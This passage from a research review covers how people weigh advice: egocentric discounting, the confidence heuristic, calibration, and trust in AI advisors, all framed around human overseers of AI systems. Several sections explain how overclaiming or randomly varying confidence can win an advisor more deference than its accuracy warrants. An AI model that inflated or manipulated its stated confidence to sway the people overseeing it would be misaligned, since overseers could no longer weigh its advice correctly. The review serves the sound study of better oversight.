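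Trouche and colleagues then used deception to separate the effect of a person's reasons from the effect of the label "your answer". In four online experiments, participants estimated life expectancy in eight countries. Later they saw each of their answers beside another participant's and could revise it. On one or two of the questions, the researchers secretly showed the participant's real answer as the advice and a different number as the participant's own. Someone who had answered 80 might read that they had said 67 and that another person had said 80.

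| Experiment | Weight of advice, ordinary questions | Weight of advice, switched questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An arbitrary number replaces the person's answer | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| 2. The person's answer to another question replaces it | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 3. As in 2, with both numbers lowered by 1 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 4. As in 3, with instructions to answer quickly | 0.16 | 0.22 |

People favored whichever number was labeled "yours", even when it wasn't the answer they had worked out. If they had favored their own answers because of the reasons behind them, the weights in the last column would be above 0.5, since the "advice" on those questions was their original answer. In the first three experiments, though, people gave the advice significantly more weight on the switched questions than on the ordinary ones, so the original answer still had some influence. Trouche and colleagues suggest that a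 number seems more believable the second time a person sees it.

These results exclude the 16 to 32 percent of participants in each experiment who said afterward that they had noticed a switch. They also don't rule out that people quickly invent reasons for any answer they believe is theirs. Telling participants to answer quickly was meant to prevent this, but they still took 5.4 seconds on average, only about a second less than in the second experiment. However, Trouche and colleagues report that people who took longer didn't discount the advice more.

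None of the three explanations is sufficient alone. People's knowledge affects how much they discount advice, and their opinion of their own ability probably does too. People also seem to favor an answer simply because they believe it is theirs.

### Is discounting a sensible precaution?

Trouche and colleagues defend this default on the grounds that other people's interests rarely match our own exactly, so it may be wise to discount what they tell us unless we have reason to trust them or they offer a good argument. On this view, laboratory participants discount advice out of a habit that serves them well elsewhere, even though the advisors in the experiment have no motive to mislead them.

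Jaquiery, in *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context*, used computer simulations to test whether such a habit could evolve. In each generation, 1,000 simulated agents made 60 decisions each, combining their own estimate with another agent's advice using a fixed, inherited weight. More accurate agents were more likely to pass on their weight, with occasional small mutations. When the advice was always honest and as good as the agents' own estimates, the population eventually settled on weighting the two equally.

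Discounting evolved under three conditions. In the first, advisors occasionally gave an extreme answer on the wrong side of the truth. In the second, advice was honest but less precise than the agent's own estimate, as it might be if advisors put in less effort. In the third, all agents were equally able and well-meaning, but some habitually expressed more confidence than others, so agents misread one another.

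Jaquiery reports that agents gave their own estimates weights of 0.7 to 0.8 when only 0.6 to 0.9 percent of the advice was misleading, or when the advice had about 30 percent more scatter than their own estimates. These weights look too high. Advice with 30 percent more scatter has 1.69 times the variance, so the formula for the best weight gives the judge's own estimate 0.63. If misleading advice is as extreme as Jaquiery describes, a similar calculation shows that roughly 10 to 20 percent of the advice would have to be misleading to justify weights of 0.7 to 0.8. The simulations show that some discounting can be sensible, but not that rare deception justifies as much discounting as people usually show.

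People do adjust to the risk of deception. In *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, Jaquiery asked participants to estimate the dates of events with help from two advisors. They were told that one would always give the best advice possible and that the other might sometimes try to mislead them, but a computer generated both advisors' answers in the same way. Even for advice they rated as honest, participants gave a mean weight of 0.67 to the trusted advisor and 0.48 to the suspect one.

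In a follow-up with many different advisors from a trusted and a suspect group, the figures were 0.55 and 0.44. Both experiments were small, with 17 and 46 participants after exclusions, and the second result was less certain. The suspicion was misplaced. In the first experiment, the advice was off by about 8 years and participants' first answers by about 19, so participants should have given both advisors far more than half the weight.

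The defense fits some of the other findings. A person who mistrusts everyone else equally has no reason to favor one stranger over another, which would explain why Soll and Mannes's participants averaged strangers' estimates. The defense explains less well why people keep discounting advice when they have good evidence about the advisor. In another part of Soll and Mannes's experiment, which Jaquiery describes, people estimated how many points basketball teams scored per game. Those with advisors more accurate than themselves took more advice than those with equally accurate advisors, but they still gave their own estimates more weight. If they were discounting as a sensible precaution, they would have discounted even less once the advisors had proved accurate.

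### When the advisor agrees

Discounting has little effect when the advice is close to the judge's own opinion, because even full acceptance would hardly change the estimate. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, measured both people's best guesses and the probabilities they assigned to all the possible answers. When a high-quality advisor largely agreed with them, people barely changed their estimates and gained little accuracy, but they became significantly more confident.

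Suppose a judge estimates 200, is 80 percent sure that the truth lies between 180 and 220, and then hears 204 from a good advisor. Even if the judge weighs both estimates equally, the estimate moves by only 2, but the judge may feel sure enough to narrow the range to 190–214. If the truth is 216, the new range misses it, although the original range included it.

Agreement between independent people justifies some extra confidence, because it is evidence that both are close to the truth. The average of two equally good, independent estimates has about 29 percent less scatter than either estimate alone. But people usually start out overconfident, and Soll and colleagues found that agreeing advice can make this worse. If the advisor relied on the same source as the judge, their agreement provides no new evidence.

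So people can underuse advice that contradicts them and overreact to advice that supports them. For example, an overseer who sees that an AI system's estimate is close to their own might become too certain of it and approve it.

### Learning from advice that one discounts

Judges also apply what they learn from advice when they answer later questions, as the experiment on distances between capitals showed. Schultze and colleagues repeated the test with 132 students who estimated the weight of objects in the room, such as a hammer and an umbrella, without touching them. A control group got no advice. The others each got advice from the best, the middle or the worst of 61 earlier participants and knew the advisor's rank.

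| Advisor | Advisor's mean error | Judges' first estimates | Judges' final estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 199% | 201% |
| Worst of 61 | 523% | 235% | 248% |
| Middle | 150% | 120% | 115% |
| Best | 33% | 84% | 62% |

By the end, students with the best advisor had an average error, measured as a percentage of the true weight, 139 percentage points lower than students with no advisor. Only 22 of those points came from revising an estimate after seeing advice on the same question. The other 117 points, or 84 percent of the benefit, were already present in their first estimates. Students with the worst advisor did somewhat worse than those with none, but the difference was not statistically significant, so they apparently avoided learning much from bad advice.

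A judge who discounts each piece of advice can therefore still learn a lot from the advisor. But this learning makes the judge's later estimates less independent. If the advisor consistently overestimates the weight of objects, the judge may adopt the same bias, and their agreement on the next object will then be weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. The students had reason to be careful because they knew the worst advisor's rank, but judges who don't know that an advisor is biased have no such warning.

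### Two ways to reduce discounting

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel tried to keep judges from forming an opinion before they saw the advice. In the first of three studies, students estimated the calories in 20 foods. One group gave a first estimate for each food and then saw five estimates from other people. The other group saw six estimates, but with a letter, such as "D", instead of the food's name, so they had only the advice to go on.

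The students who didn't know what the food was gave more accurate answers, missing by 66 calories on average, compared with 76 for the students who knew. Those who knew kept their first estimate in 52.5 percent of cases. They had six opinions, including their own, but their final answers were no better than the average of two chosen at random. They were also more confident, giving themselves a 56 percent chance of being within 15 percent of the truth, compared with 47 percent in the other group.

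In the second study, both groups saw six estimates without first making their own. The results were almost the same, so knowing the name of the food was enough to make people use the advice badly. In the third study, the students who didn't know the food estimated from five pieces of advice, then learned the food's name and could revise their answer.

| Mean error in calories | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
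|---|---|---|---|
| Judge knows the food from the start | 76 | 76 | 78 |
| Judge doesn't know the food | 66 | 66 | 64 |
| Judge learns the food after using the advice | – | – | 66 |
| Simple average of the opinions | 55 | 54 | 57 |

The third study is the closest to something an overseer could do, which is to read the advice before looking at the case. Reading the advice first reduced the error by about 15 percent compared with knowing the food from the start. Learning the food's name led students to change about 80 percent of their answers and raised their confidence from 44 to 60 percent, but it didn't make them more accurate. In every study, averaging the opinions would have worked even better.

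Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's other remedy, which leaves the judge's knowledge intact, is to have the judge answer from another person's perspective. In *When Guessing What Another Person Would Say Is Better Than Giving Your Own Opinion* (2012), people gave a first estimate, looked at several pieces of advice and then answered either for themselves or from the perspective of another judge. Those who took another person's perspective weighted the opinions more equally and were more accurate than those who answered for themselves, who stuck to their first estimates. A further study, in which nobody gave a first estimate, had similar results.

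#### What the judge's own view is worth

Hiding the case from the judge removes a source of bias but also a source of information. The lost information matters less when there are more advisors. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel calculated the average error for groups of different sizes drawn from their pool of calorie estimates. A single opinion was off by 91 calories on average, the average of two by 74, the average of five by 59 and the average of six by 55. A judge with one equally good advisor therefore gains 17 calories of accuracy by including their own opinion, while a judge with five such advisors gains less than 4.

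These figures assume that the advisors make different mistakes, as randomly chosen students mostly do. If the advisors share an error, the judge's own opinion is much more useful. Suppose the truth is 100, two advisors who used the same faulty source say 130 and 134, and the judge would have said 95. If the judge writes down 95 before seeing the advice, they will notice the gap and can investigate. If they see the advice first, they may settle on 125 and see no reason to investigate, because everyone roughly agrees. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's experiments can't show how often this would happen, because their advisors had no common source of error. But Schultze and colleagues' results show that advice changes what people later consider plausible, so an opinion formed after reading the advice is a weaker check on it.

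Writing down a first estimate may do little harm to accuracy. When Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's students knew the food, they were off by 76 calories whether or not they had to give an estimate before seeing the advice. The two figures come from separate studies, so the comparison is only suggestive. The evidence is less encouraging for choices between distinct options. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel cite an experiment by Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) in which people who had first chosen one of three options made poorer use of other group members' opinions.

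Taking another person's perspective avoids much of this conflict, because the judge can record an independent estimate before seeing the advice and then still weight all the opinions more evenly. For numerical estimates, it is therefore the better remedy when there is only one advisor or when several advisors might share an error. Reading the advice first makes more sense when there are several advisors and the overseer has good reason to think their errors are independent.

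## Judging advisors by track record and by stated confidence

How much weight a judge should give advice depends on the advisor's accuracy, which the judge usually has to estimate. Judges can go by how often the advisor has been right before or by how confident the advisor sounds now. A track record is better evidence, but judges can build one only if they learn the correct answers, and for many decisions they never do. For example, an overseer who stops an AI system from deleting a file may never learn whether anyone needed it.

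### Learning an advisor's accuracy from feedback

Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, gave 89 people almost ideal conditions for learning about their advisors. For half a second, participants watched moving dots, some of which drifted in the same direction. They marked that direction and stated the probability that their answer was within 10 degrees of the correct one. An artificial advisor then gave its own answer and confidence. Participants gave a final answer and then saw the correct direction.

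Each participant had seven advisors, one at a time, for 54 trials each. The researchers based the advisors on the participant's own earlier performance. One was a copy of the participant, and the other six each differed from the participant in a single respect: two in accuracy, two in average confidence, and two in how much surer they were when right than when wrong.

To find out how well participants could have done, the researchers built a Bayesian model, which revises its estimates by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. Like the participant, it had only the participant's and advisor's directions and stated confidences, and the feedback from earlier trials. From the feedback, it estimated how accurate each of them was, how confident each usually was, and how well each one's confidence tracked accuracy. It then calculated the most probable direction of the dots.

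In the first experiment, which had 46 participants, advice raised accuracy from 42 to 51 percent on average. Participants' final answers were still less accurate than the model's, and the table shows the gap.

| Advisor, compared with the participant | Shortfall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 20 points more accurate | 12 |
| Confidence tracks accuracy closely | 8 |
| The same in every respect | 4 |
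| 20 points less confident | 4 |
| 20 points more confident | 3 |
| 20 points less accurate | 1 |
| Confidence unrelated to accuracy | 0 |

Only the shortfalls of 4 points or more were statistically significant. The seven shortfalls average about 4.6 points, so participants gained roughly two-thirds of what their advisors could have given them. Zonca and colleagues also report an average loss of 13 percent, which isn't the average of these seven figures.

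Participants missed the most potential improvement with the more accurate advisor. They improved by 16 points but still finished 6 points below the advisor, so they would have done better by copying its answers. The model finished about 6 points above the advisor because it also used the participant's own answer.

#### Knowing the advisor and using the knowledge

Part of the loss came from egocentric discounting. Participants moved 36 percent of the way toward the advice, although their advisors were on average as accurate as they were, and they gave even the more accurate advisor less than half the weight. They also made too little use of the advisors' confidence, moving much less than they should have toward an advisor's answer when that advisor was surer than usual. Their shortfall in using changes in their own confidence was only about a seventh as large.

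Participants also underused what they had learned about each advisor. After each set of trials, they rated the more accurate advisor about 10 points above themselves and the less accurate one about 6 points below. They had noticed both differences but underestimated them. On individual trials, though, their weights responded to differences in accuracy only about a third as strongly as the model's. According to the fitted equations, an advisor 20 points more accurate than the participant should get about 0.17 more weight than an equally accurate one, but participants gave it about 0.06 more. Zonca and colleagues call this a "global-to-local" deficit, meaning that people know how good an advisor is overall but don't consistently apply that knowledge to individual cases.

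Even with feedback, participants couldn't tell the advisor whose confidence tracked its accuracy from the one whose confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. They did rate the first advisor as nearly 7 points more accurate than themselves, although it was only as accurate as they were. They seem to have noticed that its advice was useful without working out why.

Telling people about their advisors did little to improve how they weighed advice, which suggests that ignorance was not the main problem. In a second experiment, with 43 new participants, a screen showed each advisor's accuracy, its average confidence and how well its confidence tracked its accuracy, beside the same figures for the participant. The researchers explained beforehand how to read the graphs. Participants could now tell the advisors apart on all three measures, but their mean weight was 0.35, almost the same as before,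 and their weights were on the whole no closer to the model's. They still fell 10 points short with the more accurate advisor and 6 points short with the one whose confidence tracked its accuracy. They clearly improved only when the advisor was more confident than they were, where they came closer to the right weight.

This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to help overseers by showing them an accuracy score beside each AI advisor's name. However, the researchers told participants only what the figures meant, not how to use them. Showing a suggested weight for each advisor might have worked better, but the experiment didn't test this.

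People also varied widely around these averages. The third of participants whose weights were closest to the model's gained 13 points from advice on average, and 7 points even from the less accurate advisor. The third whose weights were furthest from the model's gained at most 2 points from most advisors and lost 4 with the less accurate one. People whose confidence poorly predicted their accuracy made the worst use of advice, even after the researchers controlled for their skill at the task. These people also tended to be less accurate to begin with, so the people who most needed help benefited least from advice.

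Participants received immediate feedback hundreds of times, far more often than most overseers could expect. The model also doesn't account for the effort of calculation, so people who perform worse than it does may be saving effort as well as making mistakes.

### Judging accuracy without feedback

A judge who never learns the correct answers can still compare the advisor's answers with their own. There is only one truth, so people who are often right will often agree, while independent errors pull them apart. If a yes/no question has no third answer, the judge and advisor agree when both are right and when both are wrong:

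agreement rate = judge's accuracy × advisor's accuracy + (1 − judge's accuracy) × (1 − advisor's accuracy)

A judge who is right 71 percent of the time agrees with an advisor who is right 80 percent of the time on about 63 percent of questions, and with an advisor who is right 60 percent of the time on about 54 percent. A 20-point difference in accuracy therefore produces only an 8-point difference in agreement. The difference in agreement shrinks to less than 4 points if the judge is right 59 percent of the time, and disappears if the judge is guessing. So the people who know least about a subject are the least able to identify a good advisor by agreement. Comparing answers also fails if the advisor shares the judge's mistaken beliefs or repeats what the judge seems to think.

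*Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) reports nine online experiments, with analyzed data from 360 people, that tested whether people choose advisors by agreement. Participants worked with two computer-generated advisors in turn and then chose, question by question, which one to hear from. In three experiments, they judged which of two boxes contained more dots and got no feedback. In the other six, they dated historical events, with feedback in half of them. The table shows how often participants chose the first advisor in each pair.

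| Pair of advisors | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate or less accurate | 57% | 45%* | 67% |
| More agreeable or less agreeable | 61% | 63% | 52%* |
| Accurate or agreeable | 54%* | 49%* | 83% |

*Not significantly different from 50 percent.

Without feedback, people preferred advisors who agreed with them, even on the dots task, where the researchers had made the two advisors equally accurate. When one advisor was more accurate, people could tell which one on the dots task but not on the dates task. This may be because participants were right about only 59 percent of the dates and had just 15 questions with each advisor. By the formula, the better advisor would have agreed with them on only about half a question more than the worse one, which is too small a difference to notice.

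Feedback helped, but participants could have made better use of it. On the dates task, the more accurate advisor was right 80 percent of the time and the other 59 percent. Someone who always chose the advisor with the better record over those 15 questions would have picked the more accurate one about 90 percent of the time, while participants did so 67 percent of the time.

In the last row, participants chose between an advisor who was usually right and one who usually agreed with them. On the dates task, the accurate advisor's help had reduced participants' average error by almost 10 years, and the agreeable advisor's by less than 2. With feedback, participants chose the accurate advisor 83 percent of the time. Without feedback, choices split about evenly overall, with some participants always choosing the accurate advisor and others always choosing the agreeable one.

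Jaquiery and Yeung had expected the agreeable advisor to win when there was no feedback, so people apparently also used another clue. They may have noticed which of their answers each advisor disputed. An accurate advisor mostly disagrees when the judge is wrong, and judges are usually less sure of their wrong answers. An advisor who agrees even with answers the judge doubted may seem less trustworthy. The experiments didn't test this explanation.

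The evidence that feedback removes the preference for agreement is also weaker than it looks in the table. Individual preferences varied so widely that the difference between 63 and 52 percent on the dates task was not statistically significant.

### When confidence deserves trust

A judge can learn an advisor's stated confidence at once, even if the two have never met. Suppose yes and no are equally likely answers to a question before anyone gives advice. One advisor is 90 percent sure the answer is yes, and another is 60 percent sure it is no. If both are well calibrated and their errors are independent, the first opinion gives odds of 9 to 1 for yes and the second gives 1.5 to 1 for no. Together they give odds of 6 to 1 for yes, a probability of about 86 percent, so the judge should side with the more confident advisor.

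But if the first advisor claims to be 90 percent sure of everything and is right only 60 percent of the time, the judge has no reason to prefer either answer. Following the more confident advisor is rational only to the extent that confidence rises with knowledge.

Thomas and McFadyen argued in 1995 that stated confidence often reflects knowledge when people want the same outcome. Pulford, Colman and colleagues illustrate this in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (2018) with two friends choosing a restaurant. One has heard from her sister that the Thai place is much better than the Italian one, and the other knows nothing about either. Both want a good meal together, so the first friend has no reason to exaggerate, and the second does well to defer to whoever sounds surer. A used-car dealer who is certain that a car will last five more years doesn't deserve the same deference. The dealer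 may well know more about the car than the customer does, but gains from the sale whether or not the car lasts.

Pulford and colleagues tested the argument on pairs of people who shared an interest but had different information. In the first experiment, 56 students worked in pairs to pick a culprit from nine photographs. Each student saw a composite picture like those police make from a witness's description. On most trials, one partner's picture closely resembled the culprit and the other's resembled nobody in particular. The partners could talk for two minutes but not show each other their pictures. Each earned 40 pence if both chose the culprit, 20 pence if both chose the same innocent person, and nothing if they chose different people.

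The partner with the better picture persuaded the other on 61 percent of trials, and the partner with the worse picture prevailed on 32 percent. In a pilot study, people who saw only the worse pictures and worked alone chose the culprit 7 percent of the time. People with the worse pictures who talked to a better-informed partner did so 60 percent of the time. The conversation slightly lowered the success rate of the better-informed partners, to 66 percent, compared with 73 percent for people in the pilot study who had the same pictures and worked alone.

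The second experiment replaced the faces with simple shapes that 82 participants had to match for size. Better-informed partners were more confident, averaging 84 on a 100-point scale compared with 68 for the others, and they prevailed on 86 percent of trials, compared with 8 percent for the less informed. In a third experiment, with 78 participants, half the pairs communicated by instant message. The better informed prevailed on 85 percent of trials, with no significant difference between typing and talking face to face, so people can convey confidence without being seen or heard.

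These results show that deferring to a confident partner can work very well, but they don't prove that participants were persuaded by confidence itself. The researchers varied how much each partner knew, not how confident each one sounded, and a partner with a good picture could also point out matching ears or hair. The payments also rewarded giving way, because a participant who distrusted a stubborn partner still earned more by agreeing on the wrong face than by holding out alone for the right one.

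The third experiment also found signs that people can prevail without knowing more. Whoever suggested an answer first was more likely to prevail, and this advantage was about the same for partners with weak evidence as for those with strong evidence. Partners with strong evidence made the first suggestion on 73 percent of trials, so speaking first was usually a sign of better evidence. But among partners with weak evidence, those with more dominant personalities were more persuasive.

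### The confidence heuristic

People may trust confident advisors even when those advisors know no more than others. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, reported three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisors who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One advisor was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. Students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor in all three experiments. Two-thirds said they would rather hire that advisor, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001).

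The two advisors had been right about the same number of stocks, but in the third experiment the overconfident advisor's manner led students to think the advisor had been right more often. Price and Stone concluded that people use a confidence heuristic, assuming that a more confident advisor knows more and is right more often.

Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, give reasons to doubt that the students were simply ignoring the evidence. Both advisors always predicted the same direction, but the overconfident one stated 15 percentage points more certainty. If one advisor put the chance of a stock rising at 65 percent and the other at 80, and the stock rose, the second was closer. The advisors were right about 18 of 24 stocks, so a student who judged which advisor was closer on each stock would have favored the overconfident one 18 times and the other 6 times.

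The overconfident advisor could still be the worse forecaster. Suppose the moderate advisor always claimed to be 75 percent sure and the overconfident one 90 percent. Only the moderate advisor's figure matches the 18 correct predictions out of 24. A student would notice this difference only by looking at all the predictions together or by giving extra weight to large misses. The students also had no money at stake. Following either advisor would have led them to buy the same stocks, so their preference would have cost them money only if they had used the stated chances to decide how much to invest.

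### When confident advisors turn out to be wrong

In 2007 and 2008, Tenney and colleagues proposed what Sah and colleagues call the calibration hypothesis, a rival to the confidence heuristic. In Tenney's experiments, people read about eyewitnesses, some of whom turned out to have made an error. The error greatly damaged a witness's credibility if the witness had been confident, but much less if the witness had been unsure. Tenney and colleagues concluded that people assume others are well calibrated until they have evidence to the contrary, and then judge them by whether their confidence was justified.

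If the judge knows nothing about an advisor's past accuracy, both hypotheses predict that the more confident advisor will be more persuasive. Their predictions differ once the judge has seen the advisor make mistakes. If people use confidence as a shortcut, it should still make the advisor more persuasive. If they care about calibration, confident mistakes should reduce the advisor's influence more than hesitant ones do.

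Sah and colleagues ran two studies to find out when each hypothesis holds. In the first study, 184 people estimated the weights of strangers from photographs of their heads and shoulders, dividing their confidence among 10-pound bands. Each participant had a single fictional advisor, who had supposedly seen full-length photographs. The confident advisors were 95 percent sure on average, and the unconfident ones were 30 percent sure. On the first five photographs, the accurate advisors always named the correct band, while the inaccurate ones always missed by two to four bands. Participants saw the true weight after each photograph.

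On a five-point scale, people rated accurate advisors as more credible if they were confident (4.00) than if they were not (3.67), but rated inaccurate advisors as less credible if they were confident (2.23) than if they were not (2.84). These ratings support the calibration hypothesis, but the weight people gave the advice does not. They gave more weight to advice from accurate advisors (0.84) than from inaccurate ones (0.54), and the advisors' confidence made no significant difference.

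On five more photographs, participants were still less persuaded by the advisors who had been wrong earlier. All the advisors gave correct advice on these photographs without stating their confidence, and participants received no feedback.

#### When feedback is missing or costs something

The second study repeated the task with 377 people and five photographs, but varied the feedback. One group learned after each photograph whether the advisor had been right, and another group never found out. Before each photograph, members of the third group could buy this information for one lottery ticket. They could win at most two tickets per photograph. The table shows the average weight of advice.

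| Feedback about the advisor | Confident | Unconfident | Accurate | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| For sale, bought at least once | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| For sale, never bought | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.75 |

Participants who got free feedback followed accurate advisors, and the effect of confidence was not statistically significant. Those who got no feedback followed confident advisors, moving 93 percent of the way toward their advice. A third group could buy feedback. Those who bought it behaved like participants with free feedback, and those who never did behaved like participants with none. However, participants chose whether to buy, so buyers and non-buyers may have differed in other ways. Across the whole third group, a comparison that avoids this problem, participants moved 77 percent of the way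 toward confident advisors and 54 percent of the way toward unconfident ones.

People were less likely to check on confident advisors. Among those with an unconfident advisor, 53 percent bought feedback at least once, compared with 35 percent of those with a confident one. On average, people with an unconfident advisor bought it 1.6 times out of five, and those with a confident one bought it 0.6 times. The advisor's accuracy made no difference to how much feedback people bought.

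Declining to buy may have been reasonable, since one purchase cost half the maximum a participant could win on the photograph. But participants checked the wrong advisors. They checked least the advisors whose advice they followed almost completely, although a judge has the most to lose when such an advisor is bad.

People's ratings of an advisor were also a poor predictor of how closely they followed its advice. Those who received no feedback rated a confident, accurate advisor's credibility at 3.54, while those who could see its record rated it at 4.41. Yet the weights the two groups gave its advice, 0.89 and 0.84 respectively, did not differ significantly. An overseer might likewise express reservations about an untested AI advisor and then do almost exactly what it recommends.

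### Why advisors overclaim

Advisors can learn that confidence helps sell advice. In the experiments in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (Radzevick and Moore, 2011), some participants tried to sell their advice to others. The sellers were overconfident, and overconfidence helped them sell. Sellers who competed with other advisors were more overconfident than those who each had a customer to themselves, even when some advisors were better than others.

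Suppose, for example, that two equally good advisors are each 70 percent sure of their answer, and customers buy from whoever sounds surer. One advisor can win the sale by claiming to be 80 percent sure, and the other can win it back by claiming 90. An advisor who keeps saying 70 percent gives the most honest figure but loses the sale. Customers who take the claims at face value will be much too certain, because neither advisor has learned anything new.

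If customers keep hiring the advisors who sound surest, the advisors who stay in business will tend to be overconfident, even if they all believe what they say.

Sah and colleagues' results suggest that overclaiming stops helping advisors when customers can see their record, at least if the record is bad enough. They also suggest that customers may not often see it, since people with confident advisors bought less information about them. Many professional advisors earn money when clients take their advice, whether or not it proves accurate. Paying them by a scoring rule that penalizes overclaiming would change the incentive, but somebody would have to find out the correct answers.

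### People who distrust high confidence

People differ in how they judge a confident advisor. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose tempting answers are wrong. Those who did poorly took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while those who did well tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and thought moderately confident forecasters more expert. This was true both when they rated one forecaster and when they chose between forecasters, on topics including financial advice, product performance and sports results.

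The more reflective people seem to have considered how sure anyone could reasonably be. Someone who claims to be 95 percent sure which of two evenly matched teams will win has probably misunderstood the problem. When the situation suggested a nearly certain outcome, reflective thinking no longer made a difference.

Thoughtful people may still rely on the confidence heuristic. Price and Stone found some evidence that people who enjoy thinking hard were more likely to prefer the overconfident advisor. Both findings may be right, because the puzzles test whether people check their first impressions, which is different from enjoying thought. But it is risky to assume that an overseer will see through overconfidence just because they are intelligent or conscientious.

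Palmeira and Heath also found that forecasters seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next. Forecasters whose confidence varied more could seem more expert even if their average confidence was lower. But variation is a useful clue only if forecasters are more confident when they are right. The confidence of one of Zonca and colleagues' advisors varied with no relation to its accuracy, and without an explicit description people couldn't tell it from an advisor whose confidence was informative. An advisor could therefore seem more expert by varying its confidence at random.

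### What makes the most confident advisor win

A lack of feedback is the best-established condition under which people give extra weight to confident advisors. But feedback doesn't always remove this effect. Participants in Zonca and colleagues' study saw the correct answer after every trial and still gave extra weight to advisors who were more confident on average. According to the fitted equations, an advisor gained about as much weight by being 20 points more confident as by being 20 points more accurate.

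The participants apparently didn't allow enough for each advisor's usual level of confidence. Suppose two advisors are right equally often, but one is typically 90 percent sure and the other 50 percent sure. A claim of 70 percent from the second advisor is then stronger evidence than the first advisor's usual 90 percent. The participants' adjustment for this was only about 40 percent as large as the model's. As a result, they listened too much to advisors who were always sure and too little to a cautious advisor who was unusually sure.

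Sah and colleagues may have found no such effect with free feedback because their advisors were either right five times in a row or wrong five times in a row, so participants could judge them without considering confidence. Ordinary overconfidence is much harder to detect. Suppose an advisor claims to be 90 percent sure of every answer but is right only 75 percent of the time. Over 20 answers, a well-calibrated advisor who makes the same claim would get about 18 right. The overconfident advisor would get 17 or more right almost a quarter of the time, and would then look well calibrated too. Feedback on a few cases is therefore enough to expose an advisor who is nearly always wrong, but not one who is moderately overconfident.

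The kind of decision also matters. Pulford and colleagues found that the better-informed partner prevailed more often in judgments about shapes than in judgments about faces. They suggest that people rely more on confidence when they can't easily put their reasons into words, as when judging which of two shapes is larger. When there was more to discuss, the partners compared details instead, though this led to worse decisions. In the experiment with faces, the better-informed partner seemed noticeably less persuasive when the likely gap in confidence was below about 25 points, but the researchers describe this only as a possible trend.

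Judges also differ in how much they need an advisor. Sah and colleagues' participants had made their own estimates first, but they knew the advisor had seen a full-length photograph. They had reason to think the advisor knew more and no way to check, and they followed confident advisors almost completely.

Most of these experiments gave each judge one advisor at a time. They show that people give more weight to a confident advisor, but not directly that people pick the most confident of several. Evidence about that choice comes from Price and Stone's study of students, Radzevick and Moore's study of customers, and Palmeira and Heath's study of choices between forecasters, in which the more reflective participants often chose the less confident one. An overseer is most likely to follow the most confident advisor when the advisors' records are missing or take effort to look up, and when the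 overseer has little basis for judging the answers directly.

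## How people weigh one AI advisor and its stated confidence

Many of the experiments described so far used human advisors, but an overseer's advisors are AI systems. The findings from those experiments apply to an overseer only if people treat advice from an AI much as they treat advice from a person. An AI's confidence is useful to an overseer only if the AI states it clearly and it tracks how often the AI is right.

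### Do people treat AI advice like human advice?

The cleanest test gives people identical advice and changes only the label. In 2022, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues did this with four tasks that required no special training, asking people how sure they were of an answer before and after they saw advice labeled as coming from a human or an AI. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid plotted these data in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) and found that the two labels produced similar changes in belief, though they call the evidence only suggestive. Fu and Hanaki, in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (2024), cite the same study as showing that people were more likely to respond to advice at all if the label said AI. Both accounts may be right, because a small difference in how often people respond can be hard to see in a plot of average beliefs.

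Fu and Hanaki found a much larger difference in their own experiment. At the University of Osaka, 87 students read 30 Japanese news articles. People had written some, GPT-2 (an early AI model) had written others, and the rest began with human text and ended with GPT-2's. The students estimated the percentage of each article that a person had written, saw an advisor's estimate, and then estimated again. The advisor was ChatGPT, running GPT-4, for some students and a fellow student for others. In 2025, the researchers recruited 133 more students as judges, repeated the ChatGPT condition and added two new groups of advisors.

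| Advisor | Weight of advice | Average error of the advice (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023–24 | 0.59 | 27.9 |
| Fellow students, 2023–24 | 0.33 | 28.1 |
| ChatGPT, 2025 | 0.51 | 27.8 |
| Students from the earlier sessions, 2025 | 0.32 | 28.4 |
| Linguists, 2025 | 0.55 | 30.8 |

In the first sessions, the students' first answers missed by about 29 points, so the students were roughly as accurate as their advisors. If the students' and advisors' errors were independent, the best weight for each advisor's answer was about 0.5. The students gave ChatGPT slightly more than that and fellow students much less, so the usual egocentric discounting appeared only with human peers.

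In 2025, the students gave more weight to the linguists' advice than to ChatGPT's, although the linguists' estimates were less accurate. Fu and Hanaki don't treat this as a fair test of the linguists because they hadn't paid them for accuracy, but the students didn't know the linguists lacked that incentive.

Relying more on ChatGPT also made its mistakes more harmful. Students were more likely to improve with ChatGPT than with a peer when the advice was good, but less likely to improve when it was poor.

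The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarizes a meta-analysis that seems to find the opposite. People generally preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but showed no significant preference when they only had to evaluate it. For example, people were more likely to adopt a health plan if a human recommended it, but they rated AI-generated plans just as highly when they didn't have to act on them. The preference for humans was weaker when the decision had little personal relevance.

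Having to act on the advice can't fully explain the difference, because the Osaka students also acted on it and could earn up to 2,300 yen, about 15 US dollars, for an accurate answer. But they had much less at stake than someone choosing a health plan, who has to live with the result and may want an advisor who understands their situation. The Osaka task also had a correct answer, and the students could reasonably expect an AI to be good at recognizing AI-written text. Fu and Hanaki cite Castelo and colleagues (2019), who found that people were more averse to algorithms on subjective tasks than objective ones.

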